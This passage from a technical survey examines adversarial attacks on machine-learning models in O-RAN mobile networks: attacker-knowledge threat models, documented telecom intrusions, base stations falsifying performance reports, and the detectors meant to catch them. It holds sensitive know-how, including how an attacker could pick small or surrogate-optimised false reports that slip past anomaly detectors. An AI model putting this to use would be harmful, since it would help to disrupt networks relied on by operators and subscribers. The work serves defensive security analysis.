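An outsider can guess most of a traffic-steering model's features without seeing the model, because the public specifications name the measurements that traffic steering needs. Similarly, Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows that the base station predicts channel quality from radio measurements can expect signal strength to be among the inputs. An outsider can learn more from open-source reference software, because anyone can download it and study its models. However, an operator may have replaced those models, and a manufacturer's proprietary model may not resemble them.

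An attacker can also experiment with a phone by changing one reported value, keeping the phone still and noting whether the network hands it over to another cell. Habler and colleagues assume that this lets the attacker see the model's decisions, because those decisions affect the phone. Apruzzese and colleagues assume that it does not, because a network function first combines the model's prediction with other inputs. The attacker then sees only the network's response to all users at once, which they consider too complex to be useful.

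Traffic steering seems to fall between these positions. The phone's owner can see a handover, but she does not know whether the anomaly detector had flagged her phone, what speeds the predictor returned, or whether another customer had just freed capacity. She can repeat the experiment at a quiet hour and average the results, but this takes time and leaves a record of odd reports.

The O-RAN Alliance's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) describes an intruder who queries the training database, the data streams or the model to learn which algorithm and parameters are in use, then picks the false data that would hurt that algorithm most. It also lists model stealing, in which the attacker builds a surrogate model from the target's answers to many queries. This gives an attacker who started with black-box access something close to white-box knowledge.

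The same document also describes learning about a model from physical measurements. A processor's energy use and running time may reveal the types of layers in a neural network, their order and possibly some of its settings. The attacker needs fine measurements, which a tenant on the same hardware might get. A phone could at best time its handovers, and that delay includes several steps besides the model's computation.

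An attacker's knowledge tends to grow during an attack, so a threat model should specify how much she knows at the start and what she could learn before being detected.

### How much knowledge a test should assume

Apruzzese and colleagues think that the usual assumptions about an attacker's access are unrealistic for 5G. To obtain a model's parameters, an attacker must break into well-protected equipment. Black-box access may also require a break-in, because the model's output may be visible only inside the network. An attacker with this access has already fully breached the network's security and may well have simpler ways to cause damage.

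They propose a "myopic" attacker instead, who can observe only her own phone. She knows some of the features the model uses, but not the model itself, its training data or its other inputs, and she cannot see its output. She controls what her phone does, but must guess which changes might do harm. They argue that the attack is still worthwhile because subscriptions are easy to get, more phones make it stronger, and poor service can cost the operator money under its agreements with customers. Several telecom companies they interviewed acknowledged the risk.

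In their experiments, guessing sometimes worked. A random forest trained on synthetic 5G data estimated a phone's channel quality with 95 percent accuracy. Replacing the phone's signal strength with a random value from the same dataset reduced accuracy considerably, but inflating only the number of packets or only the number of bytes had no effect. The attacker needed no knowledge of the forest, but she had to be able to change the right field.

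White-box tests are instead meant to show how much damage an attack could do, whether or not a typical attacker could carry it out. If a model withstands an attacker who knows everything about it, an operator need not worry about what a dismissed employee remembers or what was on a supplier's stolen laptop. Biggio and colleagues' advice to try gradient-based attacks on every candidate model fits this reasoning.

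The O-RAN Alliance's security assumptions also weaken the claim that inside knowledge is far-fetched. Its threat document adopts zero trust, which assumes that an adversary can always be in the network. The O-RAN Alliance (2025) reports that successful attacks on telecoms by malicious insiders acting for nation states increased in 2024. Some of Habler and colleagues' actors, such as the developer of the application that runs the model, have white-box knowledge as part of their job.

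Apruzzese and colleagues compared the two kinds of attacker directly on modulation recognition, in which a model infers from 256 signal measurements how a transmitter has encoded its data. Their myopic attacker disturbed 25, 50 or 100 randomly chosen measurements and, as a worst case, the 25 most informative ones. For comparison, they used published attacks on the same neural network. One white-box attack had been highly effective, while a black-box attack under tighter constraints had achieved much less. At high intensity, random changes also defeated the network, and they defeated a random forest trained for the same task.

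This comparison does not isolate how much knowledge helps an attacker, because the published attackers could also change all 256 measurements, and some of their advantage may have come from that write access. The success of strong random noise also shows that a white-box test limited to tiny changes does not cover the worst case. Surviving a white-box test does not prove that a model is safe either, because the search may have missed the best attack.

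The better objection to worst-case tests is that, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out, any defence may make a model less accurate when nobody is attacking, and few operators would accept poor service every day to stop a rare intruder. The loss of accuracy varies. In the channel-quality test, removing the feature under attack stopped the attack with almost no loss, although the researchers had specified in advance which feature would be attacked.

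Listing the attacker's knowledge and write access separately in a threat model narrows the dispute. Knowledge leaks, and an operator cannot take it back, so it makes sense to assume the attacker has full knowledge. Write access depends on the attacker's position, and the network's design enforces its limits. For example, a phone cannot write to a cell's load counter, however much the attacker knows. A test of attacks from phones can therefore give the attacker the model's parameters but let her change only what a phone can change.

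### What the catalogues cover

An operator can start from the threat lists that standards bodies publish, but no current list that covers AI in mobile networks provides all eight fields.

The O-RAN Alliance's threat document is the most detailed threat model. Version 5, from 2025, has entries for threats including false training data, wrong labels, stolen models, supply-chain backdoors and manipulated feedback. It classifies poisoning attackers by what they know. A black-box attacker has a compromised data source and knows only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box attacker knows the algorithm and its thresholds and can poison slowly, which makes them hard to detect. Each entry lists the type of threat, the kind of impact and the affected assets. The AI entries do not specify how many devices the attacker controls, what feedback they get or how long they need, and "compromised data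 source" could mean one phone or a whole base station.

According to the O-RAN Alliance (2026), the document had reached version 8 by February 2026, and the alliance plans to update the initial risk analysis to account for security controls specified since. Its list of mandatory controls for AI now includes preventing data poisoning, adversarial training (training on attack examples) and hiding a model's energy use and timing. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), published in June of that year, reproduces version 3, so an engineer who consults only that copy will miss changes made in later versions.

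ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) takes its attack categories from NIST, the US standards institute: supply-chain attacks, evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and prompt injection. The corresponding goals are misuse of a model, loss of availability, loss of integrity and loss of privacy. The categories mix the attacker's methods with the attacker's position. A supplier who corrupts training data commits both a supply-chain attack and poisoning, and an operator cannot tell from the label alone whether to inspect its contracts or its data. The report groups vulnerabilities by use, such as anomaly detection, dynamic optimisation and customer-churn prediction. This helps an engineer responsible for one function, but it does not show what one attacker could do to several functions from the same position.

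3GPP began its *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022) for Release 18 of its standards and placed it under change control in June 2023. The study covers only the radio access network, not the NWDAF or the rest of the core.

### One steering model, two attackers

Suppose one near-real-time RIC steers 10,000 phones across 50 cells, with 200 in each. Training happens in the SMO. Two attackers both want to crowd so many phones into one cell that service there collapses. One owns six phones, and the other has broken into a base station that runs three of the cells, including the target.

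| Field | Six phones | One base station |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Overload one cell | Overload one cell |
| Position | Valid subscriptions | Control of the central and distributed units |
| Read access | Signals and speeds at six phones | Reports from three cells and 600 phones |
| Write access | Measurements and traffic of six phones | Load, throughput and handover counts of three cells; measurements from 600 phones |
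| Knowledge at the start | The task and likely features | The same, plus the exact format and past values of the reports |
| Feedback | Whether her own phones change cell | Handover commands for 600 phones, and arrivals from other cells |
| Budget | Six subscriptions, with more phones at little cost | One intrusion; further false reports are almost free |
| Detected when | Someone compares her phones' reports with the signals the base station receives from them | Someone compares the cells' reports with the core's traffic counts or with neighbouring cells |

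An intruder in the base station has write access to the performance reports because the distributed and central units compile them, as Mayhoub and colleagues describe. She can therefore change the figures before they are sent. Encryption and authentication on E2 would not expose her, since the reports still come from the correct base station.

An attacker with six phones can add at most six to the target cell by falsifying their measurements. The cell then serves 206 phones instead of 200, a 3 percent increase that few customers would notice. She could buy 200 more phones and double the number in the cell, but the phones themselves would then cause the overload, which is ordinary denial of service and has little to do with the model.

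The other attacker reports that the target cell is empty. The predictor uses this false load for every flagged phone within range, including honest customers' phones. Suppose the target is the slowest cell in the train passenger's example. If the false load raised its predicted rate from 1 million to 6 million, the steering xApp would send her there instead of to the cell with 5 million. Suppose also that six cells border the target and the detector flags a tenth of their phones. If all the flagged phones moved, 120 would arrive and the target would serve 320, 60 percent more than before.

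Normally the network would correct this. The new arrivals get slow service, the anomaly detector flags them, and the steering xApp moves them away. But their measurements also pass through the compromised base station, which can report that they are well served, so the detector does not flag them. The attacker with six phones cannot hide other people's poor service this way.

The difference also matters during training. The six phones supply 0.06 percent of the phone records, about an eightieth of the padding devices' share in Apruzzese and colleagues' experiment, so that experiment gives little reason to expect damage across the network. The base station supplies 6 percent of the records, slightly more than the experiment's share, including every record from its own three cells. It can falsify both the features and the labels. Checking for outliers across all 50 cells might dilute its influence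 on the general model, but the training set has no records from another source to contradict what it reports about the target cell.

The two threat models also lead an operator to different tests and defences. A test of the attack through phones should alter only the measurements and traffic that a subscriber controls, and the operator could limit the damage by giving less weight to any one phone's report. A test of the attack through a base station has to alter a cell's load and its phones' measurements together and consistently. Dropping the load from the inputs would stop this attack but also remove the figure the predictor most needs to avoid crowded cells, so the operator has to get a second measurement of the load from equipment the intruder does not control.

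## Whether intruders reach the network, and why they would attack its models

In the steering example, the attacker inside a base station can do far more damage than the attacker with six phones. But she has to break in first, and once inside she has to prefer deceiving a model to everything else she could do there. The argument for worrying about her depends on four premises:

1. Intruders get into operators' networks.
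2. Once inside, they can alter data that models use.
3. Encryption and certificates do not stop them, because the false data comes from an authenticated sender.
4. Attacking a model gains them something that simpler sabotage would not.

### What intruders have reached

Security companies attribute the most widespread intrusions to a group they call Salt Typhoon. ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations* reports that more than 80 countries were affected. In the FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), agencies from 13 countries describe activity that partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon's and attribute it to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. The main targets include the large backbone routers of telecommunications providers. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025), these routers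 are often hard to monitor, and the intruders often modify the routers' firmware and configurations to stay hidden and keep their access.

CISA reports that the intruders had considerable success with publicly known vulnerabilities, and that investigators had not seen them use previously unknown ones. On the routers, the intruders copied passing traffic, some of which could contain administrators' passwords, and looked for subscriber records, network diagrams and device configurations. They also created accounts, altered access rules, sent traffic through equipment they controlled, and deleted logs or stopped routers from forwarding them to central servers.

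Intruders got into the core network of SK Telecom, South Korea's leading mobile operator. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025) gives the science ministry's account. The intruders entered in August 2021 through an internet-connected management server. Unencrypted credentials on that server gave them access to the home subscriber server, which authenticates subscribers. SK Telecom missed a chance to discover them in February 2022, when a server restarted abnormally and the company checked only one of its six logs.

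In April 2025, intruders took the data of about 23.2 million SK Telecom users, including their SIM cards' authentication keys. Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025) reports the privacy regulator's explanation that the company ran its internet, management, core and internal networks as one network, and that anyone who reached the subscriber server could retrieve personal data without a password.

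The intruders at KT, another South Korean operator, used rogue femtocells, which are small base stations that improve coverage in a home or business. The privacy regulator, PIPC (2026), found that the attackers had copied credentials from lost KT femtocells into their own and had access to KT's network from October 2024 to September 2025. KT had set the femtocells' validity period to 10 years and accepted connections from other carriers' networks and from abroad.

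Nearby phones connected to the rogue femtocells, and the attackers intercepted the codes that confirm mobile payments. They took about 240 million won from 368 subscribers. After removing duplicates, the regulator counted 16,647 subscribers whose phone numbers and identifiers leaked. The science ministry had earlier counted 22,227, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Femtocell Hacking*. The attackers could also have intercepted ordinary text messages and calls, according to the findings in Daum's *Gov't urges KT to waive contract termination fees over hacking incident*.

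The table compares the access in the three cases. Its last column lists changes to data that a model might use.

| Intrusion | Read access | Write access | Reported changes to such data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Typhoon | Traffic through the routers, logins, customer records, network plans | Router firmware, configurations, routes and logs | Missing logs, and log entries with a misleading origin |
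| SK Telecom | Subscriber database with SIM keys | Software on 28 servers, including the subscriber server | None |
| KT femtocells | Calls, texts and identifiers of connected phones | Whatever the rogue femtocells sent to KT | None |

### From stealing records to changing measurements

An intruder can steal records with only read access, but to poison or evade a model, she needs write access to something the model takes as input.

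The SK Telecom intruders were furthest from being able to do this. The subscriber server holds identities and keys, not cell load or phone throughput, so controlling it would not have let them rewrite performance reports. They might have used the stolen keys to clone SIM cards and send measurements from a phone under another subscriber's identity. The science ministry found no evidence of damage from cloning.

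The Salt Typhoon intruders were closer, because routers count the traffic that passes through them. Modified firmware could in principle return false counts to a model that predicts congestion, but the changes that CISA describes served espionage. Some of those changes would still affect a model. If a router stops forwarding its logs, an intrusion detector that learns from logs gets no record of what happens there. Some of the intruders' techniques also made their actions appear in the logs to come from a local address. This would evade a detector even if the intruders only meant to mislead human investigators.

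The KT attackers had the most direct access to measurements, because a base station produces the reports about its own cell. However, the regulator describes interception and payment fraud, and does not mention altered measurements or any KT model that used femtocell data. The attackers also had a reason to keep the femtocells working normally, since they needed phones to stay connected.

Gaps in the logs make it impossible to rule out that someone altered measurements. SK Telecom had no logs for about two and a half years of the intrusion. Asia Business Daily's *KT Liable for Penalty Fee Waiver Due to Security Lapses* reports that KT kept its system logs for only one to two months. In a separate intrusion into KT's servers, PIPC could not establish what had happened on 38 infected machines, and it found that KT had deleted logs from 10 servers. But missing logs are not evidence that anyone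 falsified measurements, and the theft, spying and fraud that investigators established do not require falsified measurements.

### What a certificate establishes

Encryption and authentication let a receiver check that a message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody changed it on the way, but not whether its content is true. For example, a distributed unit may measure a load of 30 percent, and an intruder's software may change this to zero before the unit encrypts the value and sends it over E2. The near-real-time RIC then verifies the sender, finds the message intact and passes the zero to the model.

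KT's network, by contrast, accepted impostors because the attackers had copied valid certificates into their own devices. An operator can make this harder by shortening certificates' validity periods and keeping keys in hardware that never releases them. The science ministry told KT to introduce secure boot, which lets a device start only with approved software, and to change the addresses of its authentication servers periodically. These measures help against copied devices and altered start-up software, but they may not help against an intruder who takes over a genuine base station while it is running, because that station still holds its own certificate. The operator would need another check, such as attestation of the running software.

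The ministry also told KT never to disable encryption between the phone and the core. That encryption protects calls and texts from a rogue femtocell, which only has to forward them. It cannot protect performance reports in the same way, because the base station generates them itself.

Applications on the RICs raise the same problem. Gajjar and colleagues describe O-RAN's controls, which include certificates signed by the operator, encrypted connections and integrity checks on each software package. But a package can already contain dormant malicious code when it is signed, and the signature confirms only that the package has not changed since. Most RICs do not monitor an application's behaviour after installation. An operator can also grant too much access by mistake. An xApp that only needs to read telemetry but also has permission to write it can alter other applications' inputs without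 breaking any access rule.

### The assumption of a secure base station

Some threat models exclude compromised base stations. Kumar (2024), in *AI/ML specific Threat Modeling in Mobile Networks*, a thesis with Nokia as its partner, assumes that unauthorised people cannot get into a traditional base station or its data channels, and leaves cloud-based stations for later work. Kumar argues that an attack on the station itself is not specific to machine learning and that existing security measures already address it. This is a sensible way to narrow a study, but it is not evidence that base stations are secure. Kumar still counts some people with access as possible attackers, including the operator's employees and the manufacturer's developers.

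The assumption is most plausible for a station in a locked cabinet with hardware and software from one manufacturer. It becomes less plausible when the station is split into parts, because more suppliers then have software or hardware inside the station.

Physical exposure weakens the assumption even when the station is not split. KT's own staff installed its femtocells, but on customers' premises, and the attackers copied credentials from lost devices. The case therefore supports concern about small cells in places the operator cannot guard. It is not evidence that O-RAN equipment is less secure than single-supplier equipment, and none of the three cases documents an intruder controlling an operator's full-size base station.

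The assumption also matters more in some designs than in others. Kumar places data collection, training and the finished model in the same base station, so an intruder there would mainly damage that station's model. If the SMO trains one model on reports from many stations, false data from one station can affect decisions at the others. An operator that moves training from the station to the SMO should therefore reconsider the assumption, even if the station is as secure as before.

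### Why not just switch the base station off?

An intruder who controls a base station can switch it off, refuse service to particular customers or eavesdrop on them. These are all easier than deceiving a model, which requires knowing or guessing how it responds and might still fail. Apruzzese and colleagues base their doubts about attackers with deep access on the same point.

The three intrusions support this objection. The KT attackers wanted money, so they intercepted payment codes. The SK Telecom intruders copied the subscriber database once they could reach it. The Salt Typhoon intruders redirected traffic by changing the routes directly, so they had no need to trick a model into doing it.

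The objection is strongest when the intruder can already give the commands that the model would give. If she controls the near-real-time RIC and can order handovers, she gains little by falsifying the steering model's inputs. The objection is weaker when she can change data but cannot give commands. This is true of an xApp that can write telemetry but cannot order handovers, and of an intruder in a base station who can change data but cannot command the neighbouring cells.

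Switching off a base station stops service only in its own cells, and neighbouring cells can take over some of the phones. A false report, by contrast, can draw in phones from cells that the intruder does not control, as in the steering example. *Rogue Cell* supports this directly with an experiment in which a simulated cell attracted more phones than it should have by falsifying its reports.

Gajjar and colleagues also found, using a radio testbed and an emulator, that falsified inputs reduced network performance. Their attacker altered data inside the RICs, so the result does not show what an attacker could do from a base station. An intruder could also harm neighbouring cells by transmitting interference, without attacking a model. Attacking the model, however, would let the intruder move phones between cells without sending a signal that engineers could locate.

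**Concealment.** A steering attack might be harder to identify than a shutdown, because operators notice a dead cell quickly, whereas a crowded cell may look like ordinary congestion. Intruders hid for nearly a year at KT and more than three years at SK Telecom, but they left the service working. KT discovered the problem after customers complained about fraudulent payments, and customers complain about slow connections too. The experimental evidence is mixed at best, since the detector in *Rogue Cell* recognised simulated false reports with high accuracy. Nobody has established how long an operator's engineers would take to identify a steering attack.

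Poisoned training data can keep affecting decisions after the intruder has gone, as in the energy-saving example, whereas a base station she has switched off works again once the operator regains control and restarts it. Apruzzese and colleagues' padding experiment supports part of this argument, because the effect of the false records carried over into a retrained classifier.

The usual methods of removing an intruder might also miss a poisoned model. CISA advises operators to compare each device's configuration with the authorised version and its firmware with the manufacturer's. A model trained on false reports would pass such a comparison, because the operator's own system produced and approved it. However, a change that survives removal is less useful to intruders who expect to keep their access, and the Salt Typhoon intruders maintained several ways back into the networks they had entered.

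**Selective advantage.** Falsified reports can benefit whoever sends them, whereas switching off a cell harms everyone who depends on it. Suppose two companies run cells in a shared network and earn money for each phone they serve. A company that exaggerates the quality of its cells gains customers from the other, but it would lose income if it switched its cells off. The simulation in *Rogue Cell* also supports this reply.

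This is the clearest case in which simpler sabotage would not achieve the attacker's goal, but the attacker is the equipment's legitimate owner. Better service on a few phones would hardly justify a break-in by an outsider with no commercial interest. An outsider would need a different motive, such as slowing communications across a district without causing an obvious outage. As far as investigators could establish, none of the three intrusions had that purpose.

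### The record outside the laboratory

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning or evading a machine-learning model in an operator's live network. The evidence that such attacks work comes from simulations, recorded data, emulators and testbeds.

Even if these attacks are feasible, confirmed cases could be rare because attackers have had better options or because live networks have so far contained few suitable targets. Such targets may become more common as operators hand more decisions to models.

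A third possibility is that attacks have happened and nobody recognised them. Investigators look for stolen data, malware and fraud, and a false performance report may resemble a genuine one. The KT investigation gives some idea of what a search would involve. Asia Business Daily's *KT Completes Micro-Payment Hacking Probe* reports that the company analysed more than 4 trillion records of connections between phones and base stations, covering about 13 months, and identified 20 rogue femtocell identities, up from the four it already knew of. Such records could also expose a cell that reported no load while hundreds of phones were connected to it, if they came from equipment the intruder did not control.

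The science ministry has since told KT to keep its system logs for at least a year. To confirm that someone had poisoned a model, investigators would also need the training data and the version of the model running at the time.

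## Compromised base stations that send false reports

A compromised base station is genuine equipment under an attacker's control. It holds valid certificates, the core accepts its traffic, and its performance reports reach the near-real-time RIC over the usual E2 link. The attacker may be an intruder or the company that runs the station. An attacker who controls only the E2 link can also falsify reports, but must first defeat the link's encryption and integrity checks.

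A rogue base station is the attacker's own transmitter, which imitates a genuine base station. It normally has no keys for the operator's network and cannot report to a RIC, so it can only mislead phones. The femtocells in the KT case fall between rogue and compromised base stations, because the devices belonged to the attackers but carried copies of genuine certificates.

*When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that most research on base-station attacks deals with fake or unauthorised stations. Its experiment, on a simulated 5G network, tests a genuine station under an attacker's control. The attacker rewrote commands sent to a drone through the station, after the station had removed the radio encryption. The drone followed the attacker's course while the session looked normal to its controller on the ground. The experiment did not involve a machine-learning model, but an attacker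 with this access could also change the measurements that a model receives.

Yu, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Visibility Gap*, note that O-RAN's security controls do not verify how a component behaves after it authenticates. They worry most about the radio unit, which is located at the cell site and may be managed by a third party.

### Rogue stations in self-organising networks

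The best evidence from real equipment concerns rogue base stations in 4G networks whose base stations configure, tune and repair themselves. *On the Impact of Rogue Base Stations in 4G/LTE Self Organizing Networks* (Shaik, Borgaonkar and colleagues, 2018) studies these networks, and *LTE Network Automation under Threat* (Shaik and Borgaonkar, 2018) summarises the attacks.

Every cell broadcasts an identity number. Phones report the numbers they receive and the strength of each signal, and the network uses these reports to decide on handovers and adjust its settings. A rogue station broadcasts the number of a genuine cell. Nearby phones measure the rogue signal accurately but report it as the genuine cell's, over their own encrypted connections. The network has authenticated the phones but doesn't check whether the cell they describe is genuine.

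Shaik and Borgaonkar describe three effects of an imitation base station. First, genuine stations try to set up links with neighbours that do not exist, which burdens the connections between stations. Second, a station that finds another cell using its number restarts to resolve the clash, and the restart can take seven to eight minutes. Third, phones fail to hand over to the imitation because it lacks the security keys, and they report the failure under the genuine cell's number. After enough of these reports, the network treats the genuine cell as faulty and starts to repair it or, in some cases, disconnects it.

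Shaik and Borgaonkar used a rogue station that cost about 300 dollars, along with commercial phones and self-organising base stations from unnamed makers. They kept the active attacks inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, so their claim that an attacker could stop service across two square kilometres of a city is an extrapolation. They worked out the effects on a whole network partly from equipment manuals and operators' advice. Two manufacturers, two large European operators and the industry body GSMA acknowledged the vulnerabilities.

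Unlike jamming, which has an effect only while the jammer transmits, this attack can continue to cause damage after the attacker switches the transmitter off, because the network adjusts its settings using statistics gathered over time. The tests demonstrate the danger of automating decisions on unverified measurements rather than a particular weakness of learned models, since at least the restart follows a fixed rule that depends on a single broadcast number.

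### How a false report attracts phones

*Rogue Cell* tests a compromised station against a learned model. The attacker is a company that runs cells in a shared network and earns a fee whenever it serves another operator's customer.

*Rogue Cell* gives examples of companies sharing sites and equipment, including tower companies, a British system in which four operators use the same indoor cells, and agreements between large operators in Germany and Spain. These examples do not establish that any RIC already steers phones between competitors' cells using figures that each competitor supplies. An attacker who compromised a cell through its supply chain could run the same attack in a single operator's network.

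The attacker's cell adds a calculated change to its measurements, and the traffic-steering xApps process the false values as usual. The monitoring xApp stores them in the RIC's database along with the genuine reports. False values for the attacker's own cell don't make the anomaly detector flag phones on neighbouring cells, so the attacker has to wait until nearby phones have problems that the detector does flag. For each flagged phone, the prediction xApp fits a vector autoregression, a linear model that predicts several quantities from the recent values of all of them. The false values make the forecast for the attacker's cell too high, so the steering xApp orders a handover to that cell.

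The inflated forecast can also help the attacker keep phones her cell already serves, because the steering xApp compares that cell with its neighbours before moving a phone.

*Rogue Cell* classifies the attack as evasion. But the predictor fits a model for each candidate cell from stored reports, so the false values also become training data. Whether to call the attack evasion or poisoning is therefore partly a matter of convention, as with the ten-day average in the energy-saving example.

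The attacker trains a surrogate of the predictor and uses it to search for the change to her report that maximises the loss. Maximising the loss would favour a forecast that is far too low as much as one that is far too high. In the experiment, however, the attacker sorts forecasts into poor, average, good and excellent, and searches for a report that puts her cell in a higher class than the correct one. She does this by searching for the boundary between classes, as Habler and colleagues did with signal grades. The formal statement of the attack sets no limit on the change and does not require the reported throughput and number of phones to be consistent with each other.

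### The one-cell and two-cell experiments

The simulation in *Rogue Cell* had six cells and 50 moving phones. It sent measurements to the O-RAN Software Community's near-real-time RIC, which ran the actual xApps and returned handover commands. Each attacked run started from the same conditions as an honest run. The table gives the average number of phones in the malicious cells and in the neighbouring cell that lost the most phones.

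| Scenario | Cell | Honest run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One malicious cell | Cell 5, malicious | 4.27 | 10.61 |
| One malicious cell | Cell 6, honest | 14.34 | 8.21 |
| Two malicious cells | Cell 1, malicious | 8.97 | 13.83 |
| Two malicious cells | Cell 5, malicious | 4.56 | 11.21 |
| Two malicious cells | Cell 6, honest | 14.34 | 7.23 |

With one malicious cell, cell 5's allocation of phones rose from 4.27 to 10.61, an increase of 148.5 percent. *Rogue Cell* calls this allocation "248.5% greater", but the new figure is 248.5 percent of the old one. When two cells were malicious, their combined share of the phones rose from 27 percent to half.

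The exact size of the gain is uncertain because each scenario compares one honest run with one attacked run, and starting positions strongly affect the results. Cell 3 averaged 14.01 phones in one honest run and 6.82 in the other, a bigger difference than the attack made to cell 5. Using the same starting conditions for the honest and attacked runs reduces this problem, and cell 5 gained by a similar factor both times, so the evidence that the attack increased its number of phones is fairly convincing.

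The harm to users is less clear. *Rogue Cell* states that the attack degrades their quality of experience, but does not report speeds or delays before and after the attack. The phone counts do not indicate crowding either, since in both scenarios no cell averaged more phones under attack than the busiest cell did in the honest run. If users suffered, it was probably because they ended up in a cell with a weaker signal or less spare capacity. The experiment supports the claim that a cell can take its competitors' customers, but does not show that false reports can make service collapse, as in the steering example with 320 phones in one cell.

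### A detector trained on honest reports

MARRS, the defence in *Rogue Cell*, uses autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input into a few numbers and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on honest reports should reconstruct familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. MARRS gives each cell two autoencoders. The first summarises the cell's recent reports. The second combines this summary with the average summary of the other cells and tries to reconstruct the original reports. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, MARRS labels the reports untrusted.

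After training on 10,531 records, MARRS classified 99.2 percent of the time windows in the test correctly. It caught every attack, and 95.8 percent of its alarms were genuine. The isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, also caught every attack, but only 52.2 percent of its alarms were genuine.

These results imply that about 18 percent of the test windows contained an attack and that MARRS flagged about 1 percent of the rest. Attacks would be much rarer in a live network. If one window in a thousand were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, only about 9 percent of alarms would be genuine. *Rogue Cell* reduces false alarms by raising an alarm only when most or all of several consecutive windows look suspicious. This removed every false alarm in the test but missed more attacks.

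A more basic difficulty is that MARRS learns what is normal for each cell from reports that it treats as honest. If a company has exaggerated its cells' quality since they joined the network, MARRS learns the exaggeration as normal, so the company's reports do not have to depart from the learned pattern the way a later intruder's do. *Rogue Cell* is mainly about this kind of attacker, and the test did not include one who started before the training period.

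### Random changes to phones' records

*KPI Poisoning* considers any attacker who changes reports inside a base station or on the E2 link, before they reach the near-real-time RIC. It assumes that the RIC is trustworthy, which excludes malicious applications running on it.

It rates the potential severity of false reports for six uses. The rating is high for traffic steering and energy saving, because errors could cut phones off. It is moderate for dividing capacity to meet service targets, keeping agreements about network slices, and directing antenna beams. It is low for predictions that help applications such as virtual reality adapt to the connection. The ratings are based on reasoning about each use, not on measured damage, and apply only to ordinary mobile services.

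*KPI Poisoning* tests only detection. A commercial emulator ran 50 phones and three base stations for three hours and recorded each phone's throughput, radio capacity and packet counts every second. The researchers chose some phones and periods at random. For each phone, they fitted a normal distribution to its measurements, multiplied the means and covariances by a factor between 1.2 and 1.5, and replaced the true records with values drawn from the scaled distribution. They then trained an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, to distinguish true records from false ones.

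The detector identified between 62 and 99 percent of the false records. It did better when given a longer sequence of records and when the changes were larger. *KPI Poisoning* concludes that an attacker can hide better by making smaller changes, but that these would probably also do less harm.

The detector may have responded to how the researchers generated the false values, not only to their size. A phone that is downloading a film in one second is usually still downloading it in the next. Values drawn separately from a distribution would lose this continuity, and the LSTM could detect the loss even if the averages were correct. An attacker who multiplied every true value by 1.2 would preserve the continuity.

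### Running the detector inside the control loop

Despite these limits, Mayhoub and colleagues still cite an LSTM detector as the answer to false performance reports in their 2026 survey. Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues turned the detector into a working xApp in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (December 2025). Their framework also searches E2 messages for known attack patterns and checks that xApps' code has not changed. Neither measure would stop a false load value, which appears as an ordinary number in its usual field.

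The xApp receives the reports first and stores those it accepts in a database that other xApps read. Using sequences of ten records, it caught 97.99 to 99.40 percent of false records and wrongly flagged 0.01 to 0.02 percent of true ones. The false records again had means and covariances that were too high by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, and the detector had been trained on the same kind of false data. The emulator left out fading and interference, so the honest reports were probably steadier than those from a real network.

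Checking one record took 0.15 milliseconds. The detector added an average delay of 7 milliseconds with 50 phones and 74 milliseconds with 500. These delays are acceptable for an xApp that acts on reports once a second, but too long for a 10-millisecond loop. Alimohammadi and colleagues let the most urgent xApps read unchecked reports, which leaves those xApps unprotected.

If the delay kept growing in proportion, processing records from the 10,000 phones in the steering example would take 1.5 seconds, longer than the interval between reports. A different neural network in the same tests took 0.05 milliseconds per record, or half a second for 10,000 phones. However, it raised more false alarms than the LSTM, and even the LSTM's false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent would produce about one false alarm every second with that many phones.

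Under an example policy from Alimohammadi and colleagues, the RIC discards every record it considers false, informs the administrators if the deviation is moderate or significant, and blocks the base station if the deviation is significant. Because the administrators are not told about small deviations, an attacker who keeps her changes small could send false reports for months without starting an investigation, even if the detector catches some of them.

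### The careful liar

A detector's success against random changes is weak evidence that it would catch changes chosen by an attacker. Both LSTM studies drew all their false records from inflated distributions, so neither tested the under-reported load an attacker would need to make the energy-saving function switch a cell off. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their detector might overlook slow, stealthy poisoning.

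The argument that small changes do little harm is also weaker when an attacker chooses the direction of every change, as in the earlier example of a linear score. With only six equally weighted measurements per phone, however, the advantage is modest, since the shift would be about two and a half times as large as random changes would produce.

The attacker gains more when the choice between cells is close. Suppose a flagged phone could get 5 million bits per second from an honest cell and 4.9 million from the attacker's. If the attacker raises her forecast by 3 percent, it becomes about 5.05 million and the phone goes to her cell. The customer loses 2 percent of their speed and will not notice, but the attacker collects the whole fee. The smallest change in the LSTM studies was 20 percent. *KPI Poisoning* is therefore probably right that small changes do less harm to users, but an attacker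 can still profit without harming them.

Saboteurs may also prefer modest effects. The attacker in *C-RE-ACT* (2026) wants to degrade service while making the problem look like an ordinary fault, so the operator sends it to the maintenance team instead of security. She keeps packet loss and delay within the range that congestion or a software error could cause, starting from 10 percent loss or 10 milliseconds of extra delay. This attack disturbs traffic and doesn't falsify measurements, but an attacker who falsifies reports could also keep the effects small enough to pass as a fault.

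*Rogue Cell* comes closest to testing an attacker who chooses false reports carefully, because its attacker optimises them, though only against the predictor. She already trains a surrogate of the predictor and could also train one of MARRS, then search for reports that mislead the surrogate predictor and pass the surrogate MARRS. The detection figures do not cover this attack.

### What neighbouring cells and phones can reveal

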